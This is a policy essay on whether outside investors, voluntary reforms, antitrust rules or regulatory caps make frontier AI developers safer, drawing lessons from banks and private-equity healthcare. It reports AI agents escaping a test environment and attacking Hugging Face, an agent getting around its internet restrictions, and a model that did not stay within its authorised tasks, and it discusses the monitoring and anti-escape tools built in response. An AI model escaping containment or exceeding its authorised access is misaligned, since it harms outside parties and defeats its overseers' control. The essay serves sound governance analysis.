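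Efficiency is also different from safety. A bank is efficient if it earns high profits or has low costs for its size. If it replaced a committee of five loan officers with one person, it would look more efficient until the bad loans defaulted, perhaps years later. An AI developer that halved its testing team and released its next model on time would also look more efficient.

The big banks became safer in some respects. Allen, Qian and colleagues report that the banks' bad loans fell steadily relative to the size of the economy after peaking in 2000–2001, and that the banks avoided the major problems Western banks had in the global financial crisis. The foreign investors probably had little to do with this, because the decline in bad loans began about four years before they arrived, and Allen and colleagues attribute the banks' resilience to an ownership structure in which the government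 remained the largest shareholder and kept control.

RBS was supposed to help Bank of China manage risk, but the British government had to rescue RBS in October 2008. A few months later, RBS sold its stake in Bank of China when it needed the money at home. An AI developer that brings in an investor for its expertise could also find that the investor manages risk worse than its reputation suggests, or leaves during a crisis.

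### Powerful shareholders and bank risk

The foreign investors in China had little control. In *Bank governance, regulation and risk taking*, a study of banks in many countries, Laeven and Levine (2009) found that a bank tends to take more risk when shareholders have more power over its managers. They explain that shareholders gain more from risk than lenders or managers who own no shares. A manager's salary and reputation may depend on the bank's survival, which gives her reason to be careful, but a large shareholder, who gains if a gamble succeeds, has enough votes to make her take it.

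Laeven and Levine also found that the same regulation can reduce risk at one bank and increase it at another, depending on who owns them. Requiring a bank to hold more capital usually lowers the return on each share. A powerful owner might push managers to make riskier loans to restore that return, while managers without such an owner might accept lower profits. A law requiring longer tests of AI models could have similarly mixed results, because a controlling investor might make up the lost time by cutting security work that the law doesn't mention.

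*The credit crisis around the globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) compared the stock returns of large banks during the financial crisis, from July 2007 to December 2008. The sample had 164 banks in 31 countries, each with more than $50 billion of assets (Stulz, 2012, *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*). The study used a commercial index of corporate governance to rate how well the structure of each bank's board protected shareholders. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards lost more of their value in the crisis and cut their lending more. Before the crisis, they had been no less risky than other banks.

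These boards may have done what shareholders wanted. In an earlier version of the study, with 98 banks, Beltratti and Stulz (2009) found that the quarter of banks that did worst in the crisis lost 87 percent of their value on average, after gaining 33 percent in 2006. The quarter that did best lost 17 percent, after gaining 8 percent in 2006. Investors had rewarded the activities that later ruined the banks. The study therefore gives little reason to expect a board that serves shareholders better to prevent a disaster they don't foresee, though it doesn't show that attentive boards are harmful in general.

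Large personal stakes didn't make chief executives more careful either. Stulz describes research he did with Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, which found that American banks whose chief executives owned more stock did worse in the crisis. James Cayne owned about $1.06 billion of shares and options in Bear Stearns, and Richard Fuld owned $911.5 million in Lehman Brothers. Both banks collapsed in 2008. Stulz concludes that such executives probably believed the risks they took were good for shareholders and themselves. An AI investor who thinks catastrophe is impossible will likewise see no reason to pay for precautions, however much they have invested.

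How banks raised their money was a better guide to how they fared. In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (2012), Beltratti and Stulz report that banks with more capital and more deposits did better, while those that relied on short-term borrowing did worse. An investor might therefore help a developer most by providing money with no fixed repayment date. The developer could then afford a delay even if the investor never asked for one.

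### Private equity in nursing homes and hospitals

A *private equity* firm raises money from investors, uses it to buy whole companies, and usually aims to sell them within several years. It typically pays for a purchase, or *buyout*, partly with loans that the acquired company must repay. The evidence on the effects of buyouts is unusually good in American health care, because the government records which patients it pays for and when they die.

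*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studied about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes from 2000 to 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The data covered 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The main outcome was whether a patient died during the stay or within 90 days after it.

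A simple comparison suggested that buyouts raised the death rate by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 percent of the average rate. But the homes also began admitting healthier patients after a buyout, which would lower the death rate even if care stayed the same. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this using the fact that patients tend to choose a nearby home. If two people are equally ill, the one who lives closer to a private equity home is more likely to go there, for reasons unrelated to health. Using this difference in distance, they estimated that buyouts raised deaths by 11 percent. With an average death rate of roughly 15 percent, that is about 16 additional deaths per 1,000 patients.

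An earlier version of the paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated a 10 percent increase in deaths, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. The method is most reliable for patients who choose a nursing home by distance, but a further analysis found a similar average effect across all patients. Some patients appeared to benefit slightly.

Changes in staffing probably explain part of the harm. After a buyout, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, who handle the more medical tasks, and the sickest patients seem to have received care as good as before. Lower-risk patients accounted for most of the extra deaths. Interest payments more than tripled, and the quality of care fell most at homes with large debts.

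Other studies of nursing homes are less consistent. Gupta and colleagues cite an Ohio study that found little evidence of worse quality but didn't examine deaths. They also cite Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity owners increased nurse staffing in competitive markets and reduced it where competition was weak. A new owner's effect may therefore depend on whether customers can leave. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* compared long-stay residents in private equity homes with those in other for-profit homes. Before adjustment for differences between the homes, avoidable emergency visits rose 13.1 percent more after buyouts, and avoidable hospital stays 10.4 percent more.

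Hospitals show a similar pattern for injuries. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 662,095 stays at 51 hospitals that private equity firms bought with about 4.2 million stays at 259 similar hospitals. Harm that patients suffered in hospital rose by 25.4 percent relative to the comparison hospitals, or about five more cases per 10,000 stays. Falls rose by 27 percent (HealthExec, *When private equity moves in, safety performance falls off*). Infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins, rose by nearly 38 percent, even though the patients were generally at lower risk (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospitals acquired by private equity linked to more adverse events*). Deaths did not rise, so the evidence of harm is weaker than for nursing homes.

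The change in patients matters for AI because a company can improve its safety record by avoiding difficult cases. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, studied 66 acquired hospitals and 290 similar ones. The acquired hospitals' share of births among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, fell by 12 percent. Similarly, an AI developer could report fewer incidents after an investment because it had stopped serving the customers who report them, even if its models were as dangerous as before.

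Private equity does not harm patients in every part of health care. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, which used data from 2016 to 2022, found no significant change in preventable hospital admissions and a 1.4 percent fall in emergency visits after private equity firms bought doctors' practices.

### Why factories became safer

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) reports a large drop in workplace injuries at publicly traded American companies after private equity firms bought them, and the drop lasted for years. Private equity firms also bought the nursing homes, so we can't explain both results simply by calling such owners greedy or careful.

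A factory's owner pays for much of the harm when a worker gets hurt. Suppose that each year a safety guard costs $30,000 and prevents one serious injury, which would have cost the factory $50,000 in insurance premiums, lost work and training for a replacement. The owner gains $20,000 a year by installing it. Suppose also that an extra night assistant at a nursing home costs $45,000 a year and prevents one fatal fall every two years. If the home can fill a dead patient's bed within a week at the same daily rate from Medicare, preventing the death saves the owner almost nothing.

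Records make it easier to hold owners accountable, but they aren't enough. American employers generally have to log serious injuries, and inspectors and insurers can use the logs. Nursing homes also have public ratings. These fell after buyouts, but earlier research found that families respond to such ratings weakly or not at all. AI developers don't have a common log of dangerous near misses.

A plan to sell the company soon can also encourage neglect, though it didn't prevent the improvement in factories. An owner who expects to sell in five years will still buy a safety guard that pays for itself in two, but has less reason to prevent harm that would appear after the sale. An investor in an AI developer might, for example, support cuts to long-term safety research because the next owner would bear the consequences.

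Safety and productivity often improve together in a factory, because a well-maintained machine injures fewer people and breaks down less. Some AI safety work has a similar double benefit, such as tests that stop a model from deleting a customer's files, which make it safer and easier to sell. But a safeguard against biological weapons may also block harmless questions from paying scientists. A profit-seeking investor would so be more likely to improve a developer's everyday reliability than its protection against catastrophe.

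### Buyouts and minority stakes

Private equity firms in these studies usually gained control, so they could replace managers, cut staff and borrow against the company. Most outside investors in AI have bought minority stakes, some without voting rights. Amazon couldn't order Anthropic to dismiss its safety team the way a nursing home's owner can cut nursing staff. An AI investment should therefore usually have smaller effects, good or bad, than a buyout.

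Another difference is that a buyout pays the old owners and often leaves the company with more debt, whereas an investor who buys new shares gives the company cash. Selling new shares should therefore, on its own, put less pressure on an AI developer than a buyout put on a nursing home. The two cases are more alike when the investment comes with large computing bills that the developer must pay whether or not it releases a model.

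OpenAI is far too expensive for any private equity fund to buy. Full control is more likely to pass to another technology company, as when xAI merged with SpaceX. The evidence from buyouts applies better to such a merger than to a minority stake, although SpaceX doesn't plan to sell xAI in a few years as a private equity fund would. The Chinese banks are a closer comparison for minority stakes, but they provide little evidence that the investors changed risk.

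### When an investor would make a developer safer

These cases suggest five conditions for an investor to improve a frontier developer's safety practices. The investor should lose something when the developer harms outsiders and gain little from an early release. It needs enough information and expertise to recognise a danger, and the power to act before a release. It must also be willing to keep its money in the company through a long delay. The table applies these conditions to three kinds of investor.

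| Condition | Cloud supplier | Pension fund | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses from harm to outsiders | Partly, through lost sales or tighter regulation | Yes, if the harm damages the wider economy | Yes, through public costs and lost votes |
| Gains little from speed | No, because it sells more computing | Usually, because each stake is small | Depends on its political and military aims |
| Can recognise a danger | Yes, if the contract gives it access | Only with outside experts | Yes, if it employs enough experts |
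| Can act before a release | Yes, if it can withhold computing | Rarely | Yes, with a veto or a suitable law |
| Can wait through a delay | Yes, but may still demand payment for computing | Yes | Yes, unless an election or budget cut changes its plans |

A cloud supplier has the skills and often the power to make an AI developer safer, but usually has the wrong incentive. It might insist on better protection for model weights because a theft from its data centres would damage its reputation. It would have less reason to support a six-month delay, because that could leave expensive chips idle. A supplier that trains competing models might welcome a rival's delay but use the time to catch up, so the industry might be no safer.

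A pension fund has a stronger incentive to avoid a disaster because it owns a little of almost everything. A fund with $500 billion might have $5 billion of it in one developer. Suppose an early release would raise the developer's value by a tenth, but might cause a disaster that wipes out the developer and cuts the value of the fund's other investments by 30 percent. The fund would lose money on average if the chance of disaster were above about 0.3 percent. For an investor that owned only the $5 billion stake, the threshold would be about 9 percent.

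The advantage disappears if the disaster would ruin only the developer, because the fund's other investments would be safe. The fund's small stake would also rarely give it enough votes to stop a release, and it would need outside experts to tell it when to object.

A government comes closest to meeting all five conditions, but China's big banks accumulated their bad loans under state control, partly because officials wanted to prop up failing state companies. A government that saw AI mainly as a contest with another country might also press its developer to hurry for political reasons. It would be a more useful investor if an expert safety agency held the veto and the finance ministry had no say in its use.

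Several pension funds could also invest together on the condition that independent experts test each major model, with a right to delay its release if it fails. But a developer is most likely to accept such terms when it is short of cash, which is also when managers are most tempted to cut safety work.

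## What internal reform has achieved, alone and under outside pressure

A developer can give outside experts a say over its releases without selling any shares. It can start within weeks, whereas a court-ordered breakup could take a decade. But a company can usually drop a reform it adopted voluntarily, so a reform is worth more if somebody outside the company can enforce it.

### What makes a reform binding

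A safety committee is a group of directors who can delay or stop a release. How secure its power is depends on the document that created it. If the board set up the committee by an ordinary vote, it can dissolve it the same way, unless the company has promised a government to keep it. Independent directors also keep their seats only if the people who elect them want them to stay, which is why Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose most of the company's directors.

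A company can also rewrite its safety framework. In California, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and disclose any material change within 30 days by publishing the new version and their reasons. The state can therefore penalize a developer for violating its framework, but it can't stop the developer from weakening it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. He worries that a company could technically comply with such a law while ignoring its purpose.

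Employees often see a danger first, and they need to be able to report it without losing their jobs or shares. Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees risked losing their shares under their departure agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them. SB 53 now protects employees who assess or manage serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and no company can cancel that protection.

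Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work in a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. Their contract sets what they can see, what they can publish and when they have to leave.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

The most binding reform came from a negotiation with two governments. OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025 changed the rights of a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to block it. They agreed not to object in return for several conditions. When the directors of OpenAI's business decide on safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission, not its profits. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair can't be a director of the business but can attend its board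 meetings.

These conditions didn't prevent the worst known incident. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model, and a power to stop releases does little to prevent harm that a model causes before anyone decides whether to release it.

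Anthropic weakened its main promise before these incidents became public. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it no longer had to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. No incident or law forced the change, which reflected the logic of the race models, in which a company that stops alone loses ground and makes the world only a little safer. But the leading developers are usually close together, so a promise that applies only to a clear leader may never apply to anyone.

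Both companies slowed down after their agents broke into outside systems. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. It also introduced monitoring tools that alert its safety teams within 30 minutes and automatically pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. It had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that teams that moved had to meet security targets before they could return to their old jobs. This condition protects more than a fixed return date would, because the work has to be finished first.

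OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. Giving up a finished flagship model is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that internal tests can change what a company does. However, it followed two months of bad publicity, and a release that went wrong would have cost the company more.

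On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to adopt internal controls, set up a board committee and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but it gave the companies a public commitment to live up to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the Accord when it brought in outside assessors in November.

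Anthropic's latest step, delaying its next model's main training run, is the closest thing to reform without an emergency. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry needs to slow down enough to stay safe. Anthropic had already moved the start of the run from November to January, at least six weeks later, to protect the model's weights better and improve its behaviour. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough by then, and that it is moving more than 100 further technical staff to safety and related work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

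But Anthropic had other reasons to act. It had just sold shares to the public, and Democrats who want AI legislation will take control of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). It also released two new frontier models in November, according to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

| Reform or reversal | Date | What came before it | Can the company undo it alone? |
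|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety conditions | October 2025 | Two attorneys general could have challenged its restructuring | No |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | February 2026 | No incident or law; fear of falling behind | It could restore the pledge |
| Training pauses at both companies | From summer 2026 | Agents broke into outside systems | Yes |
| Pledges to embed evaluators | September 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and public alarm | Yes, once the contracts end |
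| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Poor internal test results, after the summer's incidents | Yes |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | The same incidents and political pressure | Yes |
| Anthropic delays its next training run | November 2026 | No incident, according to Amodei; a new Congress on the way | Yes |

Most of the improvements followed an incident or a threat from a government, and the one clear reversal came when neither was pressing. The improvements still had value, since the pauses began within weeks, when a lawsuit to split either company would barely have started. But the timing suggests that internal reform depends on outside pressure, which might fade while the danger remains.

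Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on improving later models, so that people have time to study it first. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

California is trying to make voluntary reforms compulsory. On 16 November it sued OpenAI under its unfair business practice and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and missed signs of escape in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from these practices, according to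 Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. If the state wins, the court could require OpenAI to maintain a set of safety practices without changing who owns the company.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

On 12 September, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, but the results so far differ. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can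 remove narrowly defined kinds of information from METR's reports but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a removal.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

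OpenAI's evaluators have less time. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with limits on their access (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, another research group, has agreed to six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. A short visit can find existing flaws. An earlier pilot at OpenAI, for example, found weaknesses in the monitoring system that the company says it has fixed. A short visit is less useful for checking whether the company keeps its promises when a deadline approaches.

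Independence is another weakness, because the developers choose their evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, though it wants governments or a shared fund to pay eventually, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The payments are probably small for Accenture, which has annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture may have a larger conflict of interest because it also earns money by helping businesses use AI, and a finding that alarmed those businesses could reduce its sales. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has questioned METR's independence too, saying it has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

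Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). Unlike bank examiners, METR works by invitation and can do no more than publish its findings. Publication may embarrass a careless developer into fixing a problem, but in Gan's model, audits without a speed limit don't slow a race.

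### Why developers hesitate to slow down together

A developer that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors, so Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on pace (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit. The two positions may differ because they concern different kinds of cooperation.

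Sharing safety research is fairly easy to defend under antitrust law. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and in 2026 they worked with Google to stop Chinese companies from copying their technology. A joint pause is harder to defend because it resembles an *output restriction*, an agreement to sell less. Courts condemn the plainest output restrictions, such as competitors agreeing on how much to produce, without weighing the benefits.

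The most detailed plan for a joint pause, *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), may conflict with antitrust law. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer would pause some of its work, and the others would learn of the failure and pause related work too. All would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Each step makes sense for safety, but the joint pause is an agreement by competitors to stop developing products. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) raises a similar doubt about OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI and start assisting it. OpenAI can stop competing by itself, but assisting a rival would presumably need the rival's consent, which could turn the promise into an illegal agreement.

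Existing antitrust exceptions don't reach that far. A federal law on joint research reduces the damages companies might owe, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Another lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in early 2026. The comment period closed in May, and new guidelines did not immediately follow, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*.

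FTC chair Andrew Ferguson opposed withdrawing the guidelines but said in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He fears that the leading companies want rules that keep newcomers out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, also thinks existing law is enough. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

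The critics are right that an exemption could protect the leading companies. A group that sets a common pace could choose one that suits its members, and might call a smaller rival unsafe because it was cheap. But Kanter's answer, that legitimate cooperation is legal, works better for sharing test results than for pausing, because a company lawyer still has to guess whether a judge would call a six-month delay legitimate.

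In a September 2026 lawsuit, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the merged company's AI business) and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, which the plaintiffs said could harm paying subscribers (Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases receive three times their losses. If an illegal six-month slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $2 a month each, for example, their losses would be $240 million and the award would be $720 million. The leading developers could afford that, so they may worry more about a court order restricting further cooperation.

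Congress could reduce the uncertainty. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. It would help one lab warn another about a dangerous behaviour in its models but, as described, wouldn't let them agree on a pace of development.

Sacks has argued that none of this is necessary. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down whenever they like. Anthropic's delay in November shows he is partly right. But Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay like the one in November would use up half its lead, and a second would use up the rest.

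The labs have one legal way to slow down together: they could jointly ask Congress for a limit on the pace of AI development that applies to all of them. American law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation, even if it would reduce competition. If Congress passed such a limit, each lab would be obeying the law and would need no agreement with the others.

### Whether a split would make agreement harder

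A horizontal split would mean that one more company had to accept any agreement. If each lab had an independent 80 percent chance of accepting a proposed pause, the chance that all of them would accept would be 51 percent with three labs and 41 percent with four.

Keeping an agreement also becomes harder. In a standard economic model, n equal labs share a market worth 1 a year while they all keep to the agreed pace. A lab that cheats takes the whole market for a year, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. Let p be the chance each year that the race continues into the next, so that there is still a market to share. Keeping the agreement is worth

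(1/n) × (1 + p + p² + …) = 1/(n(1 − p)),

while cheating is worth 1. A lab therefore keeps the agreement only if p is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 67 percent for three labs and 75 percent for four. A lab that expects AGI to end the race soon has little reason to keep its word in either case.

Quick detection matters much more than the number of labs. If the others discovered cheating after three months instead of a year, four labs could keep the agreement with p as low as 0.75⁴, or 32 percent. Embedded evaluators who could confirm that each lab was keeping to the pace might therefore help an agreement more than avoiding a split would. The model leaves out the shared danger, which would make every lab more willing to wait.

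These numbers may underestimate the legal effect of a split. Since 1984 the Supreme Court has treated a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as a single company that can't conspire with itself. DeepMind would lose that protection if it left Alphabet. Two successors of one lab would understand each other's models and might trust each other more than strangers would. That would help them negotiate, but it might also make a judge more suspicious.

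### The Wells Fargo asset cap

Regulators can press a company to reform without breaking it up. In 2016 they fined Wells Fargo, then one of the four largest American banks, $185 million because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission. The bank later estimated that there might have been 3.5 million such accounts. It replaced its chief executive and ended the sales targets, but in 2017 it admitted that it had also charged hundreds of thousands of borrowers for car insurance they may not have needed.

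On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's total assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The bank could still lend and take deposits, but had to shrink one business to expand another. It had 60 days to submit plans for stronger board oversight and better control of compliance and operational risks. After the Fed approved the plans, the bank had to carry them out and have independent reviewers check the results. The cap would stay until the Fed was satisfied. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors that year.

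The bank expected to finish quickly, but the cap lasted more than seven years. In 2019 the bank hired a new chief executive from outside, who replaced most of the senior managers. Even so, in 2022 the federal consumer protection agency ordered it to pay $3.7 billion in fines and compensation for mishandling loans and accounts, and some of that conduct had continued under the cap. The Fed removed the cap on 3 June 2025, after the bank had met the conditions and completed the required outside review.

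The cap gave Wells Fargo's owners a reason to care about reform. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, the assets of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, grew by about 58 percent, partly through acquisitions. If Wells Fargo had grown as fast, it would have had about $1.1 trillion more in assets. At a typical profit of 1 percent of assets, it was giving up about $11 billion a year by then, far more than the original one-time fine, and the loss grew every year that the bank failed to finish its reforms.

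Wells Fargo might have improved without the cap, since it also had new managers and faced orders from other regulators. The case still shows that a regulator can keep pressure on a company for years without changing its owners.

Jeremy Kress, a law professor at the University of Michigan and a former Fed lawyer, doubted that such reforms could be enough. In *Solving Banking's "Too Big to Manage" Problem* (2019), he argued that some banks are too large and complicated for any board or group of executives to oversee properly. In his view, new directors and more compliance staff don't fix the underlying problem, which is the bank's size. He proposed that regulators make such banks sell businesses, using powers Congress gave the Fed in 1999 over financial groups that are not well managed.

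Wells Fargo eventually satisfied the Fed without a breakup, which counts against the claim that it was too big to manage. But if a frontier developer also took seven years to fix its safety practices, it would release many generations of models in that time.

Kress's argument fits Alphabet, with its many businesses, better than it fits OpenAI or Anthropic, which have far fewer employees than a giant bank. In July, they had trouble supervising AI agents, not people. The 1,200 agents in the OpenAI test exchanged more than 70,000 messages, too many for any team to read in real time. Splitting the company's staff in two wouldn't help if each half ran as many agents as before.

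### What a cap on an AI developer would copy

A government could limit the computing power that a developer uses for training and research until outside reviewers confirm that it has fixed its safety practices. The limit should cover the whole company, as the cap on Wells Fargo did, so that the developer can't move the work to another unit. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. It notes that this approach is already common in finance, where risky products also change quickly. The paper doesn't propose a cap on computing power, but its reasoning supports applying one to the whole company.

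Computing power is harder to cap than a bank's assets, because a fixed amount of it becomes more useful over time. If training costs keep halving every eight months, as in the estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite, a developer limited to its current computing power could do as much in two years as it could today with eight times as much. A rival that started with the same computing power and quadrupled it over those two years could do four times as much as the capped developer. The cap would therefore put the developer under growing pressure to reform, as the asset cap did at Wells Fargo, but it wouldn't stop the developer's models from becoming more dangerous. To prevent that, the government would have to keep lowering the cap.

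The order would also need to protect safety research. If every use of computing counted equally, managers might cut safety tests first to save capacity for the next model. The order could exempt those tests, but reviewers would then have to check that the developer wasn't labelling ordinary research as safety work.

A cap on deployment would instead limit how many customers a developer serves or how much computing it uses to serve them. This would be easier to measure and would get the owners' attention by quickly reducing revenue. But it would leave experimental models running inside the company, as they were before the Hugging Face attack, and could even free chips for research. A deployment cap would suit a developer whose customers were misusing its models. If the developer had lost control of its own agents, a research cap would be more suitable.

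Either cap would slow only one company, which in Gan's model reduces total risk fairly little. Wells Fargo's customers could move to another bank without making that bank more dangerous, but an AI developer that gained a capped rival's customers and staff might use them to speed up its own development. A cap therefore best suits a developer whose practices are clearly worse than its rivals'.

No American agency currently has the combination of inspectors and power over frontier developers that the Fed has over banks. Amodei's proposed law would provide part of this oversight by letting the authorities stop training or deployment when a model failed to meet safety standards. California's lawsuit could produce a narrower version sooner if a judge barred OpenAI from certain tests until outside reviewers had approved its safeguards. Unlike a breakup, such an order would keep the safety staff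 together, and the judge could lift it if it proved to be a mistake.

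## How to assess the safety practices of the companies left after a split

A split is much harder to reverse than a court order for better safeguards. A government that splits a developer should therefore find out early whether the resulting companies are becoming more careful, while it can still change the terms of the split. To do that, it needs measurements of the developer's safety practices from before the split.

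### Recording a baseline

Assessors should record the developer's practices before the split is announced, to serve as a baseline. Once employees hear of the split, some will leave, and managers who oppose it will have a reason to make the company look unusually careful. A company facing an antitrust lawsuit may know for years that a split is possible, as Meta did, so the baseline should rely on documents and logs from before the lawsuit. A government can compel the company to hand these over.

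For each of the last four or five major models, the record should show which dangerous abilities the company tested for, how long the tests took, what the results were, who approved the release and what happened after any failed test. A single model isn't enough, because one unusually good or bad launch would distort the comparison.

The baseline also needs a list of known but unfixed faults. Without one, each successor could blame the other for an old fault, or an assessor could count the fault as a new incident.

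### Giving every duty an owner

A breakup order should list the safety duties and make one company, and a named executive there, responsible for each. For example, if criminals misused a DeepMind model through Google's search engine after a split, the order might give Google a day to block their accounts and send DeepMind the evidence, and give DeepMind a month to retrain the model.

Some duties are easy to forget in a split, such as looking after old models that customers still use, deleting backup copies of the weights, and answering researchers who report faults to a defunct address. If AI agents are still running on the day of the split, someone also has to be able to stop them.

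The assessors could test the list with a drill shortly before the companies separate. They could simulate a theft of the weights on a Saturday night and time how long the responsible executive took to act. If two teams each waited for the other to act, the government could correct the list or postpone the separation.

### Watching the handover

The company that gives up a business has little reason to help it succeed. *Courting Chaos in Market Competition* describes this problem in mergers, where the merging companies choose which assets to sell and who buys them. They gain by picking the weakest buyer that regulators are likely to accept and selling it weak assets. Alphabet could likewise benefit if an independent DeepMind started without good security engineers. Antitrust authorities have several tools for limiting such sabotage, and a government could adapt them to protect safety.

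A *hold-separate order* requires a company to run the business it is giving up as an independent one until the transfer is complete. DeepMind would have its own manager, and Alphabet couldn't take DeepMind's best staff or cut its computing power. These orders usually also stop the two sides from sharing confidential information. That could be dangerous here, because Google's security engineers might see an attack on DeepMind and be unsure whether they could warn it. The order would need an exception for such warnings.

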